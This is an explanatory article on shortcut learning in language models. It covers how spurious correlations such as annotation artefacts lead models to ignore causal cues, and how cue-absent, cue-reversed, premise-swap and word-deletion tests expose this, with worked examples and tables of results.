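# Shortcut learning in language models when causal cues are absent or reversed

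## What are a shortcut and a causal cue?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict words from their context. People use language models to sort texts, answer questions and give advice. Many of these tasks have a correct answer, called the *label*, such as whether a review is favourable or which meaning an ambiguous word has. A *feature* is any property of the input that a model could use to reach an answer, such as a word, a phrase or the length of the text. A *shortcut* is a feature that tends to occur with a label in the training data but does not determine the correct label. The *causal cue* is the part of the input that does determine it, so changing the cue changes the correct answer. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns in training to answer from the shortcut where the task calls for the causal cue.

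The term became common through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), an article on the class of systems that includes language models. Researchers had already reported separate cases of the problem. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows in unusual places, because cows usually appeared with grass in its training pictures. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays but failed on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were symptoms of one problem, previously described under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to perform intellectual tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary signals.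 They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Writers on language models often use the word for the feature that the rule relies on.

One of their examples was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which could beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence for models of roughly that generation, most with under a billion parameters. It distinguished shortcuts based on single words, on overlap between two texts, on the position of the answer and on style. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to large models that learn a task from their prompt. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation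 for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for current systems, and counts "prefer option A" and "agree with the user" among the rules they acquire through shortcut learning.

### One example in three versions

The English word "bat" has two unrelated meanings, an animal and a wooden club. Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary both give them separate entries, according to *RAW-C* (2021), a collection of test sentences for ambiguous words. Suppose the task is to identify which meaning a sentence uses, and the word "ball" appears mostly in sentences about clubs in the training data.

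| Sentence | Causal cue | A sound reader answers | A system that follows "ball" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player swung the bat at the ball. | "swung" | club | club |
| The bat was near the ball. | none | cannot tell | club |
| The bat flapped past the ball. | "flapped" | animal | club |

In the first sentence, the cue and the shortcut support the same answer. The second is a *cue-absent input*, which contains the shortcut but not the cue. The third is a *cue-reversed input*, in which the shortcut still supports the original answer but the cue supports the other one.

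A reader who cannot tell which kind of bat the second sentence means can still sensibly guess "club", since most bats found near balls are clubs. But the reader should be less confident of "club" there than in the first sentence, because nothing in the second sentence settles the matter. A system that follows the word "ball" is equally confident in both.

Real models usually fall somewhere between these two extremes, and the mixture has a simple mathematical form. It uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other; zero means that the two are equally likely. Matton and colleagues consider a model that has learned its training data perfectly, in a setting where the shortcut and the relevant content are unrelated once the label is fixed. For such a model, in terms of the bat example,

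log-odds of "club" given the whole sentence = log-odds of "club" given the cue + λ,

where λ is the logarithm of P("ball" | club) ÷ P("ball" | animal). The shortcut adds the same amount whatever the cue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two meanings are equally common and that "ball" occurs in 40% of sentences about clubs and 2% of sentences about animals. The ratio is 20, so λ is about 3.0. On the cue-absent sentence, the model gives "club" a probability of 95% based on "ball" alone. On the cue-reversed sentence, if "flapped" by itself favours the animal by 9 to 1, a log-odds of −2.2, the total is still positive and the model answers "club" with a probability of 69%. If "flapped" favours the animal by 99 to 1, the model answers "animal", but it gives "club" a probability of 17%, compared with 1% from the cue alone. A correct answer on a cue-reversed input therefore does not rule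 out influence from the shortcut, since the cue may have been strong enough to outweigh it.

### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the difference

Developers normally test a model on data that they set aside at random before training. The test examples then come from the same distribution as the training examples, so any shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. If the presence or absence of "ball" indicates the right meaning in 97 of every 100 sentences, a system that checks only for that word scores 97%. A careful reader might score about the same, so the scores would not show which of them used the shortcut.

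Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three features distinguished the stars from the moons: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had used position. This second test is an *out-of-distribution test*, meaning that the correlations in its data differ from those in the training data. Du and colleagues cite a drop of more than 20% in BERT's accuracy between ordinary and out-of-distribution tests of language understanding.

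However, a correlation in the training data does not prove that a model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on MNLI may not use the word. To test whether a classifier used such features, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit them out of the sentences while keeping the relation between premise and hypothesis, and then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten features that had passed their statistical screening, they confirmed nine as shortcuts that BERT used, but only six for RoBERTa, a later model of similar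 design trained on the same examples.

### Two things called reversal

Researchers use "reversal" for two different operations. One changes the cue inside a single input. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples. The edits would usually change the correct label while preserving any shortcuts in the original. One sentence reports that a Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once" she was picked as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. The two versions form a *minimal pair*, which is two inputs that differ by one small edit, chosen to test whether a model's answer changes as the edit requires. "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat", from *RAW-C*, form another. Such pairs also allow stricter scoring, in which a model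 earns credit only if it gets both members right. They can expose a fault but can't prove there is none, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, because no one can write every relevant edit.

The other operation leaves the causal cue in each input unchanged and changes which labels the shortcut goes with across a whole test set. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added the word "honestly" to Yelp reviews. In the training data, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. The ordinary test set followed the same pattern, while the "anti-test set" reversed it, with "honestly" in every one-star review and no five-star review. BERT's accuracy was 63% on the ordinary test set and 36% on the anti-test set. On a second dataset, labelled by emotion, it fell from 91% to 20%.

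The opinions in those reviews were unchanged, so the reader's task was no harder. In the bat example, the equivalent would be a test set of ordinary sentences in which "ball" appeared mostly beside the animal. The term *cue-reversed input* applies only when the cue itself is edited, as in "The bat flapped past the ball". An anti-test set shows how far average accuracy depends on a correlation, while a cue-reversed input shows whether a particular answer changes when its causal cue changes.

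### What "causal" means

Here, "causal" describes how changing a feature affects the label, not how the data came into being. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, call a feature's association with a label spurious if changing the feature would leave the label as applicable as before. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives an example. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with favourable reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review favourable, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. "Amazing" is therefore the causal cue and "pizza" is a shortcut, although the two could have similar statistics in the training data.

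Edits of this sort produce *counterfactual examples*: copies of an example with one chosen feature changed and the rest kept. The label changes if the edit changes the causal cue, but not if it changes only the shortcut. "The player swung the bat at the wasp" changes only the shortcut, because the sentence no longer mentions a ball but the bat is still a club. Training data with correctly labelled counterfactual examples added are called *counterfactually augmented data*. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) distinguish sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the answer, from invariance tests, which change something that should not affect it.

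Which words count as the causal cue does not depend on whether the text or the label came first. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sorted language tasks by this order. When a linguist marks up the grammar of a sentence, the text exists first and the label follows from it. When someone writes a review, the opinion exists first and shapes the words. Editing a published review changes the label that correctly describes the text, but not what its author thought of the film. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that the same edit makes sense under both accounts. If the text comes first, the editor changes the words that determine the label, and if the opinion comes first, the editor supplies the review that would have existed had the opinion been the opposite and everything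 else the same. In either case a horror film remains a horror film, so the editor keeps the word "horror" and reverses the verdict. The order does matter for some training methods, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

The task affects whether a feature is a shortcut or a causal cue. If the task were to identify a film's genre, the word "horror" would be the cue and the verdict on the film would be irrelevant. Eisenstein therefore argues that spurious features cannot be meaningfully defined without knowing the task, and that counting correlations cannot replace that knowledge.

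Some words are neither clearly shortcuts nor clearly causal cues. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in an inference task. Blanking out "Spielberg" leaves the review as favourable as before. In the inference task, the hypothesis that a differential "will not grow" contradicts the premise that it compounds to a hefty sum over time, but with "not" blanked out, no one can tell what the label should be. The paper describes this difference with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. The director's name is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because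 whether it creates a contradiction depends on the words around it.

"Not" can therefore be both part of the causal cue and a shortcut. A competent reader has to use it, but a model that relies on it alone, answering "contradiction" wherever it appears, is making an error. A model that changes its answer when someone deletes "not" may still be reading the sentence correctly. Joshi and colleagues point out that, to catch the error, a tester has to keep "not" and change the rest of the sentence so that the correct label changes.

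## Why does training teach a model the shortcut?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly its predictions fit the training data. The usual loss for choosing between labels is cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives each label the probability with which it occurs among inputs of that kind. So if a shortcut correlates with the label in the training data, a model that ignores it has a higher loss than one that uses it.

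### The shortcut as evidence

In the bat example, the shortcut adds a constant to the log-odds. This formula follows from a causal graph that Matton and colleagues use to describe how texts arise. The binary label Y produces the relevant content C, and C and the shortcut S together produce the text. Y and S are correlated, but S does not influence C. In one of their examples, the texts are short biographies, the label is attorney or paralegal, the content is the description of the person's work, and the shortcut is gender, which shows in names and pronouns. Content and shortcut are independent given the label, so male and female paralegals have the same kinds of duties.

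The ideal predictor, whose accuracy does not depend on the correlation between Y and S, uses C alone. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly uses both. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

P(Y=1 | C, S) ÷ P(Y=0 | C, S) = [P(Y=1 | C) ÷ P(Y=0 | C)] × [P(S | Y=1) ÷ P(S | Y=0)].

The two factors separate because C and S are independent given Y. Taking logarithms turns the product into the earlier sum, where λ is the logarithm of the last factor.

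Suppose the two classes are equally common and the shortcut appears in 90% of class 1 examples and 10% of class 0 examples. Its presence then adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of class 1. The table shows the result for three inputs that contain the shortcut.

| Log-odds from the cue | Probability of class 1 from the cue alone | Trained model's probability | True frequency of class 1 if the correlation reverses |
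|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cue) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| −1 (weak reversed cue) | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| −3 (strong reversed cue) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

As in the bat example, the shortcut outweighs the weak reversed cue but not the strong one. Both probabilities are correct on the training distribution. For example, 77% of the training inputs with the shortcut and the weak cue belong to class 1. Using the shortcut is the best policy on that distribution, and it does harm only when the correlation changes.

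A causal cue can also be informative and still never decide an answer. Suppose the cue points to the right class 80% of the time, a log-odds of 1.4, while the shortcut does so 90% of the time, a log-odds of 2.2. Because the shortcut has the larger log-odds, the model follows it whenever the two conflict. This model scores 90% on an ordinary test and 10% when the shortcut's correlation reverses, while a model that used only the causal cue would score 80% on both. A developer who compared them by ordinary test accuracy would choose the model that follows the shortcut.

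Matton and colleagues produced this failure in six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The models learned to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. In the training data, the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and the test data reversed these proportions. The researchers measured how often a model rated a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.077, compared with 0.791 for models trained on data without the correlation. For the biographies, where gender was the shortcut, the figures were 0.378 and 0.945. The formula would predict this smaller fall if a description of someone's work is a stronger cue than these models' grasp of a mathematical argument. The formula also suggests correcting a model after training by averaging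 its predictions over different values of the shortcut.

The formula does not explain where the correlations come from, or why a real model may learn less about the cue than the data allows.

### How annotators create the correlation

Some correlations come from the world, such as "bat" usually meaning the club when "ball" appears nearby. Others come from the way people build datasets. For SNLI, a large set of natural language inference examples, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one "neutral" sentence that it neither entailed nor contradicted. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had relied on a few habits that left words in the sentences that hint at the label.

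Annotators often wrote an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause that the caption did not mention. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or described someone as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Sentence length was another clue, since half of the sentences with at least 12 words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed.

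The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence was about puppies running "to catch a stick". Using such clues together, a simple classifier that never saw the captions labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label.

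None of this makes any single example wrong. If two dogs are running through a field, there are animals outdoors. The problem is the distribution of examples, and deleting some of them may only move the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed examples and become a shortcut to those labels.

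A small bias is enough, and more data does not cure it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a simple model of data collection. A person draws examples from a pool in which a certain word goes equally often with labels 1 and 0. Whenever the word appears with label 0, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. For every example with the word and label 1 that gets through, only 1 − r get through with label 0, so the share of label 1 among examples with the word is

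1 ÷ (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. If r is 0.5, it is 67%, and to reach the 90% of the worked example the person would have to reject eight out of nine. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. Chance could easily produce a share of 52.6% in 100 occurrences of the word, but in 10,000 occurrences it is more than five standard errors from an even split.

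Gardner and colleagues found significant correlations of this kind for a very large number of words in SNLI, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). To test whether a model had learned them, they trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with it with the 50 least correlated. The strongly correlated words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this bias may not affect the model's predictions on whole sentences.

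### Too few counterexamples

Training data usually contain some examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label. A model can learn to distinguish the shortcut from the causal cue only from these examples, because the two give the same answer on all the others. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted such examples in two datasets. In MNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the words of its premise is usually entailed. Only 727 of about 393,000 training examples had a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise but not entailed by it. In a set of 364,000 pairs of Quora questions, labelled by whether they mean the same, only 247 pairs used exactly the same words but had different meanings.

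The 727 counterexamples mattered even though they were few. Tu and colleagues tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. In one pair, the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". A BERT model trained only on MNLI scored 50%, the same as guessing. The standard BERT, pre-trained on a large body of general text, scored 62.5%, and the largest version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%. The researchers then removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. General pre-training therefore helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but they still needed those examples in the training data.

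How many counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the cue is to read. The questions "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" differ only in word order. The same models scored between 36% and 43% on a test made of such pairs. When Tu and colleagues trained them directly on nearly 12,000 such pairs, the models improved slowly and struggled to reach 90% accuracy. With the same number of HANS examples, every model soon reached 100%.

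In the extreme case, the dataset has no counterexamples, so P(S | Y=0) is zero and the constant in the formula is infinite. Matton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every value of the shortcut occurs with both labels. Without that assumption, a rule based on the shortcut and a rule based on the cue may fit the training data equally well, and what the model learns depends on which rule training finds more easily.

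### Easy features first

Each small training step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is given by the *gradient*. With cross-entropy loss, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label. An example whose correct label has a probability of 0.95 contributes a tenth as much as one at 0.5. If a model learns the shortcut first, it soon predicts most examples with high confidence, and little gradient remains for learning the causal cue.

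The name for this effect, *gradient starvation*, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with a small network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift then opened a narrow gap between the groups, so that the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to separate them, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost entirely. Neither longer training nor several standard methods against overfitting changed this.

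The paper also proves a general version. If the training examples mix a stronger and a weaker feature, the trained network responds less to the weaker one as the strength of the stronger one increases. The proof covers two features, two classes and an idealised, extremely wide network. The effect is not always harmful, since a network that responds less to weak features may avoid fitting noise if the strong feature remains reliable.

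Gradient starvation is less complete when the training data includes counterexamples to the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gets 95 of 100 training examples right, and a model that has learned only the shortcut gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Each of the 95 examples contributes 0.05 to the gradient, for a total of 4.75. Each of the five counterexamples contributes 0.95, also for a total of 4.75, so these five examples account for half of the training signal that remains. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that in capable models, the counterexamples' larger share of the signal can be enough to overcome the preference for simple features.

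The timing that Tu and colleagues observed fits this account. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary examples stops improving may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

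*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the same preference by treating learning as compression. A learner has to describe both its rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but it is described only once, while the bits saved by better predictions grow with the number of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut is right 95% of the time, which leaves about 0.29 bits per example to describe, and that the causal cue is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to state. The cue gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut were always right, it would give the shorter description however many examples there were. More data therefore helps against a shortcut that sometimes fails, though Marty and colleagues also identify cases where it leads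 a learner to complex features that are unreliable. In their test on partly synthetic data, neural networks moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicts.

The direct evidence on language models is about the order in which they learn. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training, reviews findings that their predictions first follow the frequencies of single words and that a mechanism for predicting each word from the one before it forms early. It cautions that models may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent in the data. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the starvation argument to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If the loss curves much more steeply in the directions that encode syntax than in those that encode meaning, syntax dominates each training step and the model learns meaning more slowly.

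A recent theory attributes shortcut learning mainly to how many examples the model uses in each training step. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training examples as players that reinforce either a shortcut part or a core part of the network. They derive that computing each step from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. The derivation assumes that the network has already split into these two parts, and the experiments used only pictures of coloured digits, so the work is weak support for any claim about text. Developers also routinely train language models in batches, and the models still learn shortcuts, so random batches are at best a partial protection.

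### Should any single word predict the label?

If shortcuts begin as correlations between words and labels, one remedy would be to remove all such correlations, which Gardner and colleagues treat as an ideal. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. With two labels, P(Y=1 | word) would be 0.5 for every word. They argue that language understanding is such a task, because meaning depends on how words combine. On this view, even the correlation between "amazing" and favourable film reviews is spurious, because a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and does not judge a review by that word alone.

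Eisenstein replies to this argument in the paper that was the source of the earlier "pizza" and "amazing" example. Eisenstein builds a miniature language whose sentences have three parts: a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "was not", and a description such as "delicious" or "disappointing". The verb phrase and the description determine whether the sentence is favourable, and the food makes no difference. In this language, a word that is uninformative by itself is different from a word that is safe to ignore, which is one that can be changed without ever changing the label. Gardner and colleagues treat these two properties as one.

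| Word and data | Does it predict the label by itself? | Can changing it change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| "pizza", where 80% of sentences about pizza are favourable | yes | no |
| "delicious", in ordinary reviews | yes | yes |
| "delicious", where negation is perfectly balanced | no | yes |

In the last row, half of the favourable sentences say "was delicious" and half "was not disappointing", while half of the unfavourable ones say "was disappointing" and half "was not delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often with each label, even though a reader needs it to tell praise from complaint. In practice, people write "was delicious" far more often than "was not disappointing", so "delicious" predicts praise even in data that no annotator has biased. A larger grammar requires more such balances, and Eisenstein concludes that data meeting the ideal would be vanishingly rare.

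The two sides differ partly in purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps a system built to classify reviews accurately, but they want the correlation removed to test whether a machine understands how language expresses opinion. Eisenstein agrees that a model that relies on negation being rare has not mastered the task and may fail where negation is common. He is concerned with which correlations threaten a model in use, and would focus dataset cleaning on words like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them would not affect it. The first correlation in the table may reverse if tastes in food change, while the second would reverse only if "delicious" changed its meaning or negation became much more common.

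Gardner and colleagues have some evidence that models generalise better when their training data contains fewer single-word correlations. Earlier researchers had selected the SNLI examples that were ambiguous to a model during training, and models trained on these generalised better than models trained on the full set. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer word correlations in that selection than in a random sample of the same size. But the selection may differ in other ways, so the reduction in correlations may not have caused the improvement.

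*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much discards meaningful information. Balancing the word "pizza" across positive and negative reviews would require only more complaints about pizza and more praise for sushi. Balancing "delicious" would require about as many reviews that call food "not delicious" as reviews that call it "delicious", and a model trained on them would learn a frequency of negation never found in real reviews.

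## What happens in inference tasks when the deciding words are deleted or changed?

In natural language inference, the correct label depends on two sentences together, a premise and a hypothesis. The hypothesis "A man is sleeping" has no correct label by itself. Deleting the premise therefore removes the causal cue but leaves any shortcut in the hypothesis. Changing only a few words of the premise can reverse the correct label.

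### Deleting the premise

A *hypothesis-only baseline* is a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. If it scores higher than always choosing the most common label would, the hypotheses must contain annotation artefacts that hint at the label. The simple classifier that got 67% of SNLI right was one of these baselines. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, trained 12 larger models in the same way. The best of them labelled 61.7% of MNLI correctly, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) applies the method to a new Hebrew dataset.

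These hypothesis-only scores are evidence about a dataset. They do not show that a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise, because the baseline is a different model trained without premises. A tester could instead give the hypothesis alone to a model trained on both sentences, but such an input is unlike anything in that model's training data. As Elazar and colleagues point out, the answer may then reflect how the model behaves on unfamiliar input, which may differ from how it treats complete pairs.

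### Swapping the premise

The *Counterfactual Attentiveness Test* replaces the premise with one from another example. Suppose a model answers "entailment" for the premise "The other men shuffled" and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". If the premise is changed to "The dog barked", the two sentences are unrelated and the correct label is "neutral", so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The test includes only examples for which the model first gave an answer other than "neutral", and it tries five random premises for each. The score is the percentage of answers that change.

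The method depends on random pairs being unrelated. The researchers checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand, and 92% to 100% were unrelated. They left out SNLI, where "neutral" was correct for only 70%. Its premises are photo captions, and its annotators assumed that "a man" in one sentence and "the person" in the other were the same individual, so two random sentences often contradicted each other.

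The ten datasets covered inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. The table gives results for models fine-tuned, or trained further on the task itself, on the eight text datasets. It leaves out models that did no better than chance on the ordinary task.

| Dataset | Task | Most common label (%) | Best score from one part alone (%) | Answers that changed after the swap (%) |
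|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | inference | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| RTE | inference | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | inference | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| Quora questions | paraphrase | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | reading | 33.4 | 98.5 | 97.6–99.5 |
| DuoRC | reading | – | 73.2 | 96.5–98.2 |
| NewsQA | reading | 28.8 | 96.8 | 98.9–99.7 |

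On NLVR2, one of the two image datasets, 93% to 96% of answers changed, whether the researchers replaced the text or the images. On VQA 2.0, the other dataset, about 89% of answers changed when they replaced the question, but only about 64% when they replaced the picture.

The reading datasets show that a baseline poorly predicts a model's behaviour. The question-only model for SQuAD 2.0 found the correct answer 98.5% of the time after the researchers had inserted it into an unrelated passage, yet models trained on the real passages nearly always changed their answer when the passage changed. MNLI had strong artefacts, and its models relied on them. Its lowest score, 46.9%, came from a model that had barely learned the task, since its accuracy was 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% with the hypothesis alone. The other 11 models kept their original answer after 18% to 36% of the swaps.

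A model can become more accurate while responding less to the premise. GPT-3, a large model that learned the task from its prompt, improved from 53.7% to 77.4% accuracy on MNLI when the prompt included nine worked examples, but the share of its answers that responded to a new premise fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

A high score on the test does not rule out other shortcuts. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share many words would pass, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. When the researchers added swapped pairs to T5-large's training data, its score rose from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy, but the model could have achieved this just by learning to answer "neutral" for sentences with little in common.

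### Deleting nouns or verbs

A finer kind of deletion keeps both sentences and removes one class of word. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*) tested eight large language models and some smaller fine-tuned ones, without retraining them, on items with every noun or every verb removed. Earlier work had found that people struggled to label many items after such deletions.

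The study used MNLI, RTE (a small dataset with two labels) and ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models, which left fewer artefacts. To compare models of different ability, the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that survived:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) ÷ (score on intact text − chance).

For example, a fine-tuned RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% with nouns deleted from the text. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72% (R = 72).

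Deletion also made many models favour a single answer. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. This bias lowers accuracy even if the model can still tell the items apart. The researchers corrected for it by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI from 22 to 49.

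Each pair of numbers in the table gives R without nouns, then R without verbs. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. In this study, open-weight models are those anyone can download, and hosted models are those that run only on a provider's servers.

| System | Type | MNLI R | RTE R | ANLI R | MNLI accuracy, intact (%) | RTE accuracy, intact (%) | ANLI accuracy, intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
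| RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 72 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 24 / 66 | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open-weight | 63 / 74 | 40 / 73 | 29 / 60 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | open-weight | 70 / 79 | 30 / 76 | 19 / 49 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | open-weight | 68 / 76 | 40 / 66 | 14 / 50 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | open-weight | 47 / 66 | 29 / 76 | 25 / 56 | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
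| GPT-4o | hosted | 56 / 71 | 48 / 75 | 26 / 64 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | hosted | 49 / 64 | 37 / 73 | 25 / 58 | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | hosted | 36 / 50 | 17 / 63 | 23 / 47 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | hosted, reasons first | 43 / 60 | 34 / 87 | 38 / 68 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

The figures for RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 are not corrected for answer bias, so they may understate what those models retained. RoBERTa's ANLI figures come from a larger version of the model.

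Without nouns, every system that answered directly kept far more of its performance on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference. OLMo 3 32B scored 10 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version on intact ANLI, but the two kept almost the same share of their MNLI performance. Since the gap appears in such different systems, the datasets are probably its main cause. Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. That result comes from one model and 400 items per task.

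### Why does accuracy survive?

A model might recognise test items even without their nouns because it memorised them from its training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this by searching a public collection of training text used for the OLMo models' predecessor. They found the premises of 72% of first-round ANLI items but only 21% of MNLI items, even though performance held up less well on ANLI. They also compared items with and without a matching premise within each dataset. Only seven of the 80 comparisons across the open-weight models showed a reliable difference, and these differences went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrased copies, and nobody outside the companies knows what the hosted models' training data contained.

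Some models' results on MNLI suggest that they rely on shortcuts. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses and called the items it got right "easy". When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", it lost more on easy items. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model followed the same pattern, which would be expected if all three relied on those small words. The hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on the rest without nouns.

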